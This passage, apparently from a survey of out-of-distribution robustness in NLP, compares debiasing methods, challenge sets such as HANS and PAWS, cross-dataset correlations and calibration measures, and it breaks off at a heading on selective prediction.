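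Tuning on the test set adds to the gains. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of one learned-mixin variant on HANS, and called this an important caveat. For a fair comparison, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tuned γ on HANS. Their HANS score rose from 69.3% to 72.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell to 82.8%. The HANS improvement was about the same as that from choosing checkpoints on HANS.

Average accuracy also doesn't show that the models predict non-entailment more often after training. In the runs of Sanh and colleagues, accuracy on the entailment half fell from 98.1% to 81.1% as accuracy on the non-entailment half improved. For Clark and colleagues' product of experts, they list 64.7% on the entailment half and 71.2% on the non-entailment half. If that model started near 98% on entailment, as BERT usually does, the method made it misclassify about another third of the entailment pairs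 while raising overall accuracy by 5.5 points.

The drop in MNLI accuracy comes largely from the examples that the training loss down-weights. In *Mind the Trade-off*, adding the bias model back at test time restored MNLI accuracy but also brought back the poor HANS score. Performance drops more on QQP because more of its examples are easy for the bias model. The overlap-based bias model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP training pairs, compared with 12% for MNLI. With the shallow bias model from the unknown-biases paper, product of experts lowered the F1 score on QQP duplicates from 87.9% to 77.4%.

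Part of a gain may not come from the bias model. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT to imitate its teacher without any flattening, HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. This step uses no information about shortcuts, yet it accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points that the full method gains, so any method that adds a teacher needs this control.

### Why scores on FEVER-Symmetric disagree

Published scores for product of experts on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric range from 57% to 66%, with baselines mostly between 55% and 56%. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) helps explain the spread by reimplementing several methods in one codebase.

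| Study | Bias model | Ordinary BERT | Product of experts | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Claim only, trained jointly | 56.5 | 66.3 | Not given |
| Mendelson and Belinkov | Claim only, trained jointly | 56.0 ± 2.0 | 61.9 ± 1.6 | 5 |
| Mendelson and Belinkov | TinyBERT, trained first | 56.0 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 3.6 | 5 |
| Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | Claim only, trained first | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 5 |
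| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT, trained first | 55.1 ± 1.5 | 60.0 ± 3.3 | 6 |

The studies differ in the bias model, in whether it trains before or alongside the main model, and in the number of runs. None of these differences explains the 66.3% well, since the rerun with the same kind of bias model and joint training reached only 61.9%. Belinkov is an author of both papers, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely. The other four results lie within two points of each other, so a reasonable estimate of the gain is about 4 to 6 points.

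The low end of the range is also doubtful. Sanh and colleagues list a product-of-experts score of 57.5% for Schuster and colleagues, but the paper by Schuster and colleagues reports a score of 61.6% for reweighting and no product-of-experts result.

Copying results between papers has also mixed up the two versions of the test. The unknown-biases paper compares the 66.2% of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues with its own baseline of 63.1%, which reduces a gain of 9.8 points to 3.1. A baseline of 63.1% is typical of version 2, where *Mind the Trade-off* has 64.4%, while the original baseline of 56.5% fits version 1. Papers also disagree about how the method affects accuracy on the FEVER development set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a rise from 86.0% to 86.5%, but Sanh and colleagues give 84.5% for the same model and saw a fall from 85.6% to 82.0% in their own runs.

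### When the bias model already knows the test

McCoy and colleagues built HANS so that three heuristics would fail on it. Clark and colleagues' bias model for HANS uses two of those heuristics, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' uses all three. A gain on HANS therefore shows that the method suppressed a shortcut its designers had named in advance, but it is little evidence that the method suppresses any other.

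Clark and colleagues provide direct evidence that debiasing works better when the bias model matches the test. On a reading comprehension test with distracting sentences, they compared a bias model based on word matching with one that ignored pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never repeat those from the question. Using this one fact about the test raised the F1 score of their best method from 48.3% to 51.8%.

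Suppressing one shortcut also did little to reduce reliance on another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against cues in the hypothesis, such as negation, its accuracy rose by 1.7 points on the hard part of MNLI's mismatched set, but it scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below the baseline of 61.9%. Debiasing against overlap raised HANS accuracy but added only 0.4 points on the hard part. Multiplying in both bias models kept most of both gains, with a score of 68.0% on HANS and an increase of 1.1 points on the hard part. The method can therefore handle two shortcuts at once if researchers have already identified both.

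Some evidence suggests a wider benefit. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained models on SNLI, debiased them against hypothesis cues, and found gains of 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten other datasets. But they adjusted the strength of the debiasing on each dataset's development set, which a user facing an unfamiliar shift could not do.

The objection applies to papers that present a higher HANS score as better language understanding. It matters little to someone who knows the shortcut and wants to remove it, but that person could instead add HANS-like pairs to the training data, which brings BERT to 100% on HANS with no loss on MNLI.

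### Bias models that do not name the shortcut

The obvious response is to let the bias model learn the shortcuts itself. Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT, a 4-million-parameter BERT, trained on the same data as the main model. It scored 67% on MNLI, 99.8% on the entailment half of HANS and 0.4% on the non-entailment half, so it had learned the overlap shortcut. In 43% of 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence, it answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it answered "entailment" and the sentences shared many words.

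The unknown-biases paper instead uses a full-size BERT with very little training, for example three passes over 2,000 MNLI pairs. The method relies on the observation that BERT learns an artificial shortcut early in training, reaching 100% accuracy on pairs where the shortcut works and almost 0% where it fails. Nine of ten models trained this way scored 79% to 85% on pairs that overlap features can solve and 56% to 59% on the rest. The tenth never learned the task. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) derives the bias model from the main model's shallow layers rather than a separate network.

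On HANS, these methods gain about as much as those that name the shortcut. They still depend on several assumptions:

- **Shortcuts are easier to learn than the task.** A shortcut that only a large model can find will escape a small bias model. Easy but valid inferences will look like shortcuts and lose weight. This probably explains the higher cost on MNLI.
- **The bias model has the right strength.** When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model reached 97% on the non-entailment half of HANS, but only 3% on the entailment half and 28% on MNLI. It had learned to avoid the answers that the bias model would give, right or wrong. A paper that reported only the 97% would have announced a triumph.
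- **The training data contain exceptions.** If the shortcut never fails in training, the bias model makes no confident mistakes for the main model to learn from. Sanh and colleagues saw the benefit shrink as an artificial shortcut approached 100% reliability.

Researchers can also unknowingly use their knowledge of the test when they choose how strong to make the bias model. Utama and colleagues guard against this with a rule based only on training data, which says the bias model should score 60% to 70% on unseen training examples and be more than 90% confident in over nine tenths of its answers. The evaluation is harder to fix, because a method designed for unknown shortcuts is still scored on HANS, whose shortcut is well known in the field.

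The same paper gradually restores the weight of easy examples during training to recover in-distribution accuracy. When it restored the full weight by the end of training, the gain on PAWS disappeared. A model can evidently relearn the shortcut late in training, so anyone who fine-tunes a debiased model further should repeat the challenge test.

### Shortcuts that remain readable inside the model

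A model may stop following a shortcut in its answers while still representing it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the main model's internal representation of a sentence pair. One probe has to say whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, another whether the hypothesis contains a negative word. They measure how easily a probe can do this by

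compression = bits needed to send the answers without the representation / bits needed with it

A higher score means the information is easier to read. For overlap, BERT scored 1.9 before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary training on MNLI. All eight debiased versions scored higher, between 3.6 and 4.9. They also did better on the non-entailment overlap pairs of HANS, with 53% to 75% accuracy compared with 39% for the ordinarily trained model. Within one method, increasing γ from 1 to 4 made the overlap information steadily easier to read.

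The gain on the challenge set correlated positively with compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. The exception was negation in MNLI, where the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the usual 5% level on its own. The direct comparison with ordinary training is more convincing, though on SNLI two debiased versions had lower compression than the baseline.

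Readable information need not be harmful. A model has to detect that two sentences share their words before it can check whether the order matters, and the work of Bhaskar and colleagues on attention heads suggests that BERT does build on such features. Mendelson and Belinkov say that the increase in readability is not necessarily a bad trait. Their results do rule out the claim that these methods work by removing the shortcut from the representation. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) confirms the pattern for other methods and proposes one, DCT, that lowers readability. DCT also scores 68.3% on HANS, so a method can score well without increasing readability.

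### A few counterexamples do much of the work

All these losses increase the influence of training examples on which the shortcut fails. Tu and colleagues show that such examples matter a lot even in ordinary training. On HANS, BERT scored 49.9% without pre-training and 62.5% with it, while RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. The pre-trained models lost most of their advantage when the researchers removed the non-entailment pairs with the highest overlap from MNLI. These pairs made up 6.4% of the training set, far more than the 727 pairs with full overlap, so pairs with partial overlap must help too. Pre-training seems to let a model learn more from a few counterexamples, but the model still seems to need some.

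RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture as BERT-base but was pre-trained on more text, scored 74.1% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. No debiased BERT-base in the table above scored that high, and RoBERTa also gained on MNLI.

A debiased model that trains for longer than its baseline could gain for that reason alone. In runs by Tu and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on the MNLI and QQP development sets levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap non-entailment pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. The size of the effect is less certain. Tu and colleagues compare their 62.5% with the 53.8% of an earlier study, but Sanh and colleagues reached 62.4% with three epochs. The curves from Tu and colleagues' own runs are therefore better evidence than that comparison.

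**Multi-task learning.** Tu and colleagues also trained one model on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each.

| Model | HANS, MNLI alone → with other tasks | PAWS-QQP, QQP alone → with other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5% → 68.2% | 36.1% → 45.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% → 72.8% | 42.6% → 51.7% |

Accuracy rose slightly on QQP and fell by about a point on MNLI. The extra data for QQP included HANS, but leaving HANS out lowered the PAWS-QQP score by only 0.6 points. Leaving out 228 QQP pairs with identical words but different meanings lowered it by 7.7 points, to 38.2%, while leaving out 228 random QQP pairs lowered it by 1.6. Less than 0.1% of the training set therefore accounts for most of the gain. The other tasks apparently helped the model learn from counterexamples already in the QQP data.

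Even so, 45.9% is far below the 71.8% that a model gets by rejecting every PAWS-QQP pair. Tu and colleagues suspect that PAWS needs more examples. When they trained directly on about 12,000 pairs from each challenge set, all models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. The method's benefit to BERT was also uneven within HANS. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on the overlap part but only from 52.7% to 53.1% on subsequences. Of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, 85% are of the overlap type, so the model improved where it had examples to learn from.

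### Debiasing work since 2025

Newer methods still use the same test sets. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first estimates which words most affect a model's prediction. A bias model then predicts the label from those words alone. The more confident its prediction, the more likely the method is to mask the words, and a penalty in the loss keeps the main model's predictions similar with and without the mask. No one has to name the shortcut, but the method assumes that very influential words are suspect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these words may be the ones that matter, so they mask them only some of the time.

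| Test set | BERT-base | DBR |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| HANS | 62.4% | 68.6% |
| FEVER | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1% | 59.2% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| QQP | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| PAWS | 33.5% | 41.8% |

The best feature of these results is that DBR doesn't meaningfully reduce in-distribution performance. Its gains on the challenge sets are no larger than those reported in 2019 and 2020, and the results table doesn't include the spread across seeds. Li and colleagues also took several competing scores from an earlier paper, so small differences between DBR and those methods are weak evidence of which is better.

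Other recent work applies debiasing to much larger models. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) compares an automatic method, ICD, with Razor, which relies on prior knowledge of the bias. ICD did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both HANS and PAWS, while Razor lost accuracy on PAWS. This supports the objection to methods that need the shortcut specified in advance. The HANS gains in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) are mostly on the non-entailment pairs, so they need checking against accuracy on the entailment half.

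*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) questions testing one shortcut at a time. Each of its test examples contains three or five kinds of bias, and it uses HANS as the single-bias comparison. The paper tests Qwen3-235B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.1-8B on both, along with four debiasing methods made for large language models. Unlike HANS, a test of this type can expose a method that reduces a model's reliance on word overlap but not on negation.

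## Whether a result on one test set holds on others

Most papers on OOD robustness use one OOD test set per task, and readers tend to take a good score on it as a sign that the model would do well on others. Boglioni and colleagues tested this for natural language inference by scoring the checkpoints of each fine-tuning run on seven OOD test sets and checking whether those that did well on one set also did well on the rest.

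### Removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy

Two OOD scores from the same run will often correlate simply because both rise as the model learns the task. A partial correlation removes this common cause:

1. For each checkpoint t, record the ID accuracy s(t) and the accuracy on each OOD set d, written s_d(t).
2. For each OOD set, fit a curve f_d that predicts its accuracy from the ID accuracy.
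3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the residual, e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s(t)).
4. Correlate the residuals of two OOD sets across the checkpoints.

The result can differ sharply from the ordinary correlation, as in this invented example with four checkpoints and straight-line predictions:

| ID accuracy | HANS | Predicted | Residual | PAWS | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
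| 60 | 53 | 52 | +1 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 70 | 53 | 54 | −1 | 53 | 52 | +1 |
| 80 | 55 | 56 | −1 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 90 | 59 | 58 | +1 | 55 | 56 | −1 |

The correlation between the HANS and PAWS scores is 0.67, but the partial correlation controlling for in-distribution (ID) accuracy is −1. Whenever this model does better on HANS than its ID accuracy predicts, it does worse than predicted on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues applied the method to OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models with 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model three times on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, training only a small set of added weights. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the premise entails the hypothesis. They then tested it on seven OOD sets: whichever of MNLI and SNLI it had not been trained on, HANS, PAWS, RTE, SciTail (based on science exam questions), WNLI (about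 what a pronoun refers to) and ANLI (written by people to fool existing models).

They found no general pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations consistently stronger. The accuracies of the two largest models after training on 128 SNLI examples make the practical problem clear:

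| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scores 86.0% on MNLI but performs at chance on PAWS, so a paper that tested it only on MNLI would call it robust. Which model looks better also depends on the test set. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail but trails by 20 on PAWS.

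These accuracies are more convincing than the partial correlations. When a model scores close to chance on a test set throughout training, its residuals are mostly noise, and their correlation with anything else could easily be positive or negative. After training on 128 examples, all four OPT models had average WNLI scores between 49.9% and 52.2%. Partial correlations within a run also don't show whether a model that beats another on HANS will beat it on PAWS too, which is what most readers want to know.

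The experiments cover only one task, and 128 examples are about 0.03% of the MNLI training set. Rankings can change with the amount of training data. With 32 SNLI examples, OPT 13B beat OPT 30B on six of the seven OOD sets, but with 128 examples OPT 30B won on all seven. Boglioni and colleagues removed the neutral examples, so their models trained only on entailment and contradiction. Many non-entailment pairs in HANS could count as neutral, so some of the low HANS scores may reflect the lack of neutral pairs in training.

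### An audit of 101 pairings

Whether a result carries over also depends on how hard the second test is. Gupta and colleagues collected the training and test sets used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 train-test pairings, which use 13 training sets. They fine-tuned 19 models on these sets and set aside 14 pairings as no longer difficult, because at least one accurate model performed almost as well on the OOD set. Many of the 14 pair one set of film or product reviews with another, but they also include training on MNLI and testing on SNLI.

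For each pairing, the audit lists the model with the smallest drop from in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. T5 is a family of text-generating models from Google, and DNLI is a set of inference pairs from dialogue.

| Training set | Test set | Model | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | SNLI | T5 11B | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| MNLI | MNLI, hard part | T5 11B | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| MNLI | DNLI | GPT-2 | 81.7% | 66.9% |
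| SNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | T5 11B | 92.1% | 98.9% |
| SNLI | HANS, constituent | DeBERTa-v3-large | 92.2% | 71.2% |
| SNLI | HANS, subsequence | T5 3B | 92.2% | 70.3% |
| QQP | Pairs from Twitter | OPT 125M | 88.8% | 85.6% |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | T5 11B | 92.1% | 50.8% |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | OPT 13B | 78.8% | 74.5% |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | OPT 13B | 78.8% | 79.6% |

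The three HANS scores are also the best that any sufficiently accurate model reached on those parts, but they come from three different models, all trained on SNLI rather than MNLI, so they can't be combined into a HANS score for any one model. Even within HANS, success on one part does not carry over to the others. A model can be nearly perfect on pairs where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words and still fail on many pairs where the hypothesis copies several of them in a row.

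The contrast is even larger for QQP. A small OPT model lost only 3 points on Twitter pairs, while a T5 model almost 90 times its size lost 41 on PAWS-QQP. Even the best PAWS-QQP score in the audit, 50.9%, is well below what a model would get by labelling every pair as not a paraphrase.

OPT 13B had the smallest drop on FEVER-Symmetric, but another of the 19 models may have scored higher and still lost more relative to its ID score. The ID score also appears to cover three labels, whereas FEVER-Symmetric has two, so OPT 13B's apparent gain of 0.8 points on version 2 is not evidence that it handles the symmetric pairs better than ordinary ones. Even so, its 74.5% on version 1 is well above the 58.3% that BERT reached in 2019.

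Choosing the model with the smallest drop in accuracy can favour weak models. For MNLI and the subsequence part of HANS, this method picks OPT 125M, which scored 74.4% and 56.1% respectively. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5 11B on WANLI, an inference dataset that crowd workers and a language model produced together. By their standard, this model did not fail on any part of HANS, which they attribute to better training data. That is plausible, but the model's ID accuracy was only 78.3%, which leaves less room for a drop.

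### When ID accuracy is a good predictor

Results are more consistent across natural shifts than across challenge sets. An early example is a 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, whose title states the main result. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), one of the paper's tests takes models trained on SST-2 film reviews and evaluates them on IMDb reviews. The audit by Gupta and colleagues lists this pairing among the 14 that are no longer difficult. T5 11B scored 96.0% on SST-2 and 95.3% on IMDb, so ID accuracy now predicts OOD accuracy almost exactly, but the test can hardly separate good models.

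*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to eight GLUE tasks with 13 OOD datasets. It tests models trained on MNLI on the mismatched set, SNLI and SICK (a smaller set of sentence pairs), and models trained on QQP on Twitter pairs and MRPC (another paraphrase dataset). It also includes HANS, but as a test for models trained on RTE, so a GLUE-X score for MNLI does not measure reliance on the overlap shortcut.

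Yang and colleagues conclude that ID and OOD performance have a linear relationship on most tasks, but that the correlation is extremely weak for QQP and MRPC. Their published averages for 19 models allow a check:

| Training set | Range of ID scores | Range of average OOD scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 81.9–89.5 | 69.7–77.6 | 0.98 |
| QQP | 88.6–90.6 | 64.8–77.2 | 0.71 |
| MRPC | 84.5–92.6 | 57.8–72.7 | 0.60 |

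On these averages, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is moderate for QQP. ID accuracy is still a poor guide for choosing a QQP model, because all 19 models score within two points of each other on QQP but are spread over 12 points on the OOD sets. For instance, T5-base and XLNet-large both scored 90.06 on QQP, but 73.2 and 65.3 respectively on the OOD sets. For MNLI, by contrast, one more point of ID accuracy went with about one more point of OOD accuracy.

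An average over OOD sets can hide which set causes the drop. T5-large scored 88.8% on MNLI and 76.4% on average over the three OOD sets. If the average weights the sets equally, and T5-large lost nothing on the mismatched set and 1.3 points on SNLI, as the larger T5 did in the audit, then it scored about 53% on SICK. Nearly the whole drop would then come from SICK. Gupta and colleagues criticise GLUE-X for including the mismatched set and SNLI, which strong models already handle well, while leaving out DNLI.

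Part of the drop also comes from harder or less familiar examples, since people do worse on them too. Annotators who had seen a few in-distribution examples averaged 81.3% on the out-of-distribution sets, compared with 87.1% for people on the original tasks. Human scores therefore fell by 6.7% in relative terms, while those of the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell by 16.3%.

BOSS, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, covers five tasks. Each task has a large ID dataset (MNLI for inference) and three OOD datasets, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). Its creators roughly estimated how far each test set is from the training data by measuring the similarity of the datasets' sentence representations. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarises the result as a positive correlation between ID performance and OOD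 robustness. However, one of the sentiment datasets, DynaSent, has examples designed to mislead models, so a BOSS average mixes natural shifts with adversarial examples.

A correlation across very different models does not help much in comparing models that are nearly equal on ID data. GLUE-X includes both small and large networks, and the better ones tend to be better on every test set. But the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues were nearly equal on MNLI and differed widely on HANS. Comparing two training methods for the same model is usually more like comparing these BERT runs.

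### Why challenge sets and natural shifts rank models differently

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two types of distribution shift from an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+, and the distinction helps explain these results. In a diversity shift, the test data contains kinds of input that the training data did not cover, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, a misleading link between a feature and the label changes or reverses. Moving from travel guides to dialogue is mainly a diversity shift, while HANS is mainly a correlation shift because full overlap predicts entailment in MNLI but not in HANS.

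Let k be the share of test pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, w a model's accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut works, and v its accuracy on the pairs where it fails. Then

accuracy = (1 − k) · w + k · v

Suppose model A relies heavily on the shortcut, with w = 95% and v = 30%, and model B relies on it less, with w = 90% and v = 70%.

| Share of pairs on which the shortcut fails | Model A | Model B |
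|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| 11% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 50%, as in HANS | 62.5% | 80.0% |
| 72%, as in PAWS-QQP | 48.3% | 75.6% |

The models are the same in every row. Model A scores higher when exceptions to the shortcut are rare, but model B scores higher once they make up more than a ninth of the test set. A natural shift often leaves exceptions about as rare as they were in training, so the ranking on in-distribution data tends to hold. Challenge sets deliberately include more exceptions, which can reverse the ranking.

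The same arithmetic applies to debiasing methods such as product of experts, which gain accuracy on HANS but lose some on MNLI. On a naturally shifted test set with few exceptions to the heuristics HANS tests, a model trained this way would probably do worse than ordinary BERT. Both results would be correct, but a paper that reported only one would mislead readers about the other.

The formula simplifies real shifts, because unfamiliar text can also change w and v. A model might handle word order well in short template sentences and badly in long encyclopaedia sentences, so even two correlation shifts aimed at the same shortcut can give conflicting results.

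### When the OOD set has the same shortcuts

More troublingly, a low k in a natural test set lets a model score well on OOD data by using the shortcut it learned in training. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in question answering, where the model has to find a question's answer in a passage. The paper ranked several models trained on the SQuAD dataset in two ways.

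The first ranking used accuracy on five OOD datasets, and the second used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance by dividing the SQuAD validation set into examples that a shortcut can solve and examples that it can't, then calculating the proportional drop in accuracy between the two parts.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ) / 2. They also trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the shortcuts.

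| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ), when used as a test | Average accuracy drop without the shortcut, when used for training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

The paper also gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA elsewhere, which leaves the order unchanged. NaturalQuestions puts only about 55% of model pairs in the same order as the shortcut ranking, little better than chance, while the ordinary ID test does so for 85%. Picking the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that depends on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the most robust model. NewsQA has a high τ overall, so a test can rank most models sensibly and still put the wrong one first.

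The ID test has an advantage in this comparison, since Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance on shortcuts with the same SQuAD examples. But the result for NaturalQuestions is poor even allowing for that, and the last column suggests one reason. Models trained on the OOD datasets learned the same types of shortcut as models trained on SQuAD, so the datasets must share them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on TriviaQA was among the most reliant on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was still the best test for detecting them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions mostly measure how well a model handles their unusual formats, which include features such as markers between sections of the text.

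The same problem probably affects MNLI and SNLI, since crowd workers left similar cues in the hypotheses of both. T5 11B loses only 1.3 points between them, which is good evidence that it can handle premises from a different source, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on cues in the hypothesis.

### Choosing tests for a particular claim

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) recommends that researchers consider dataset biases, changes of domain and adversarial attacks together. That is sensible for a claim about general robustness, but a narrower claim needs fewer tests, as long as the tests match the claim. Gupta and colleagues similarly advise researchers to name the type of shift they are targeting.

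| Claim | Suitable tests | Reason for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| A method reduces an MNLI model's reliance on overlap | HANS by part and label, SNLI pairs with full overlap, entailment pairs with low overlap | Tests the same shortcut in templates and human writing, and checks for the opposite bias |
| An MNLI model handles new kinds of text | DNLI, SICK and SciTail, with results listed separately | The mismatched set and SNLI are too easy for strong models and share MNLI's artefacts |
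| A QQP model works on text from other sources | Twitter pairs and MRPC | Both change the source, while PAWS-QQP mainly tests word order |
| A FEVER model uses the evidence | FEVER-Symmetric version 2 and the real edits in VitaminC | Covers both invented and real changes of fact |

Before using a natural test set, a researcher can check whether it shares a known shortcut with the training data. For MNLI, the researcher can score a hypothesis-only baseline on the new set. If the baseline clearly beats always guessing the most common label, the hypothesis cues also predict labels on that set, and a good score from the full model may partly depend on them. The baseline does so on MNLI's mismatched set, which is therefore unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on hypothesis cues.

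Researchers should fix the list of tests before seeing the results, because with seven OOD sets it is easy to find one on which a new method wins. Reporting the scores separately is also better than averaging them, since an average of OPT 30B's scores on MNLI and PAWS would not describe its behaviour on either.

For a claim about one application, the most relevant test is a sample of labelled examples from that application. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested how well ten such examples can rank models with similar ID accuracy. On three synthetic tasks, accuracy on the ten examples ranked 90% to 95% of model pairs correctly. This accuracy was also a strong baseline on HANS and PAWS, where more complex methods based on which words influenced the prediction helped only in some cases.

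Singhal and colleagues deliberately included models that differed widely, including some trained on small amounts of the target data. Ten examples can distinguish a model that scores 50% from one that scores 90%, but the standard error for a model with 70% accuracy is 14 points. With 200 examples, the standard error falls to about 3 points, still too large to detect most of the gains reported in debiasing papers.

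## Measures that accuracy leaves out

Two models with the same OOD accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to the people who use them. Suppose that three models each label 80 of 100 pairs correctly, with different levels of confidence (the probability that a model gives to its chosen label):

| Model | Confidence and correct answers | Calibration error | Error rate on its more confident half |
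|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 pairs, 45 correct; 70% on 50 pairs, 35 correct | 0 points | 10% |
| B | 80% on all 100 pairs, 80 correct | 0 points | No half stands out; 20% overall |
| C | 99% on 50 pairs, 50 correct; 85% on 50 pairs, 30 correct | 13 points | 0% |

Model C's confidence is higher than its accuracy, but it would be the best choice for someone who can pass half of the pairs to a human checker.

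### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of its answers at 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ_k (b_k / n) · | acc(k) − conf(k) |

Here b_k is the number of predictions in bin k and n is the total number. For model C, this gives 0.5 × |100 − 99| + 0.5 × |60 − 85| = 13 points.

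In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained models on SNLI and tested them on MNLI. They also trained models on QQP and tested them on TwitterPPDB, a set of paraphrases from Twitter. The table gives ECE in points, computed with ten bins and averaged over five runs.

| Training set → test set | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI (ID) | 1.02 | 1.33 | 2.54 | 1.93 |
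| SNLI → MNLI | 8.79 | 12.78 | 7.03 | 3.62 |
| QQP → QQP (ID) | 3.37 | 3.65 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | 9.79 | 8.38 | 8.51 | 9.55 |

On MNLI, RoBERTa's calibration error is less than a third of ESIM's. On TwitterPPDB, the pre-trained models are more accurate than the older ones but no better calibrated than ESIM, so pre-training does not reliably improve calibration on out-of-distribution data.

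Temperature scaling takes little compute. It divides the model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing the chosen label. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's calibration error on MNLI from 3.62 to 1.46 points, but on TwitterPPDB only from 9.55 to 7.86. The best T for RoBERTa was 1.39 on QQP and 2.79 on TwitterPPDB, so a T fitted to in-distribution data is far too low for the tweets. Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards 90% confidence in the correct label instead of 100%. It lowered BERT's calibration error on MNLI from 7.03 to 3.74 points but raised it on SNLI from 2.54 to 7.12.

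Later results for fine-tuned models are less encouraging. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) found that fine-tuning can make calibration worse and that temperature scaling does not improve it on OOD data. This may not contradict the MNLI result, because the paper's opening comparison shows only how confident models are on OOD examples, not whether that confidence matches their accuracy. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, summarise later findings that smaller models are better calibrated on ID data and larger ones on OOD data. The SNLI and MNLI rows fit that pattern, but the Twitter row doesn't. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) still uses the same pairs of datasets and proposes the remedy named in its title.

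A model that chooses between two labels can't be well calibrated on a challenge set where its accuracy is far below 50%, because its confidence in its choice is always at least 50%. BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP is 33.5%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) there is at least 16.5 points at any softmax temperature.

### Selective prediction

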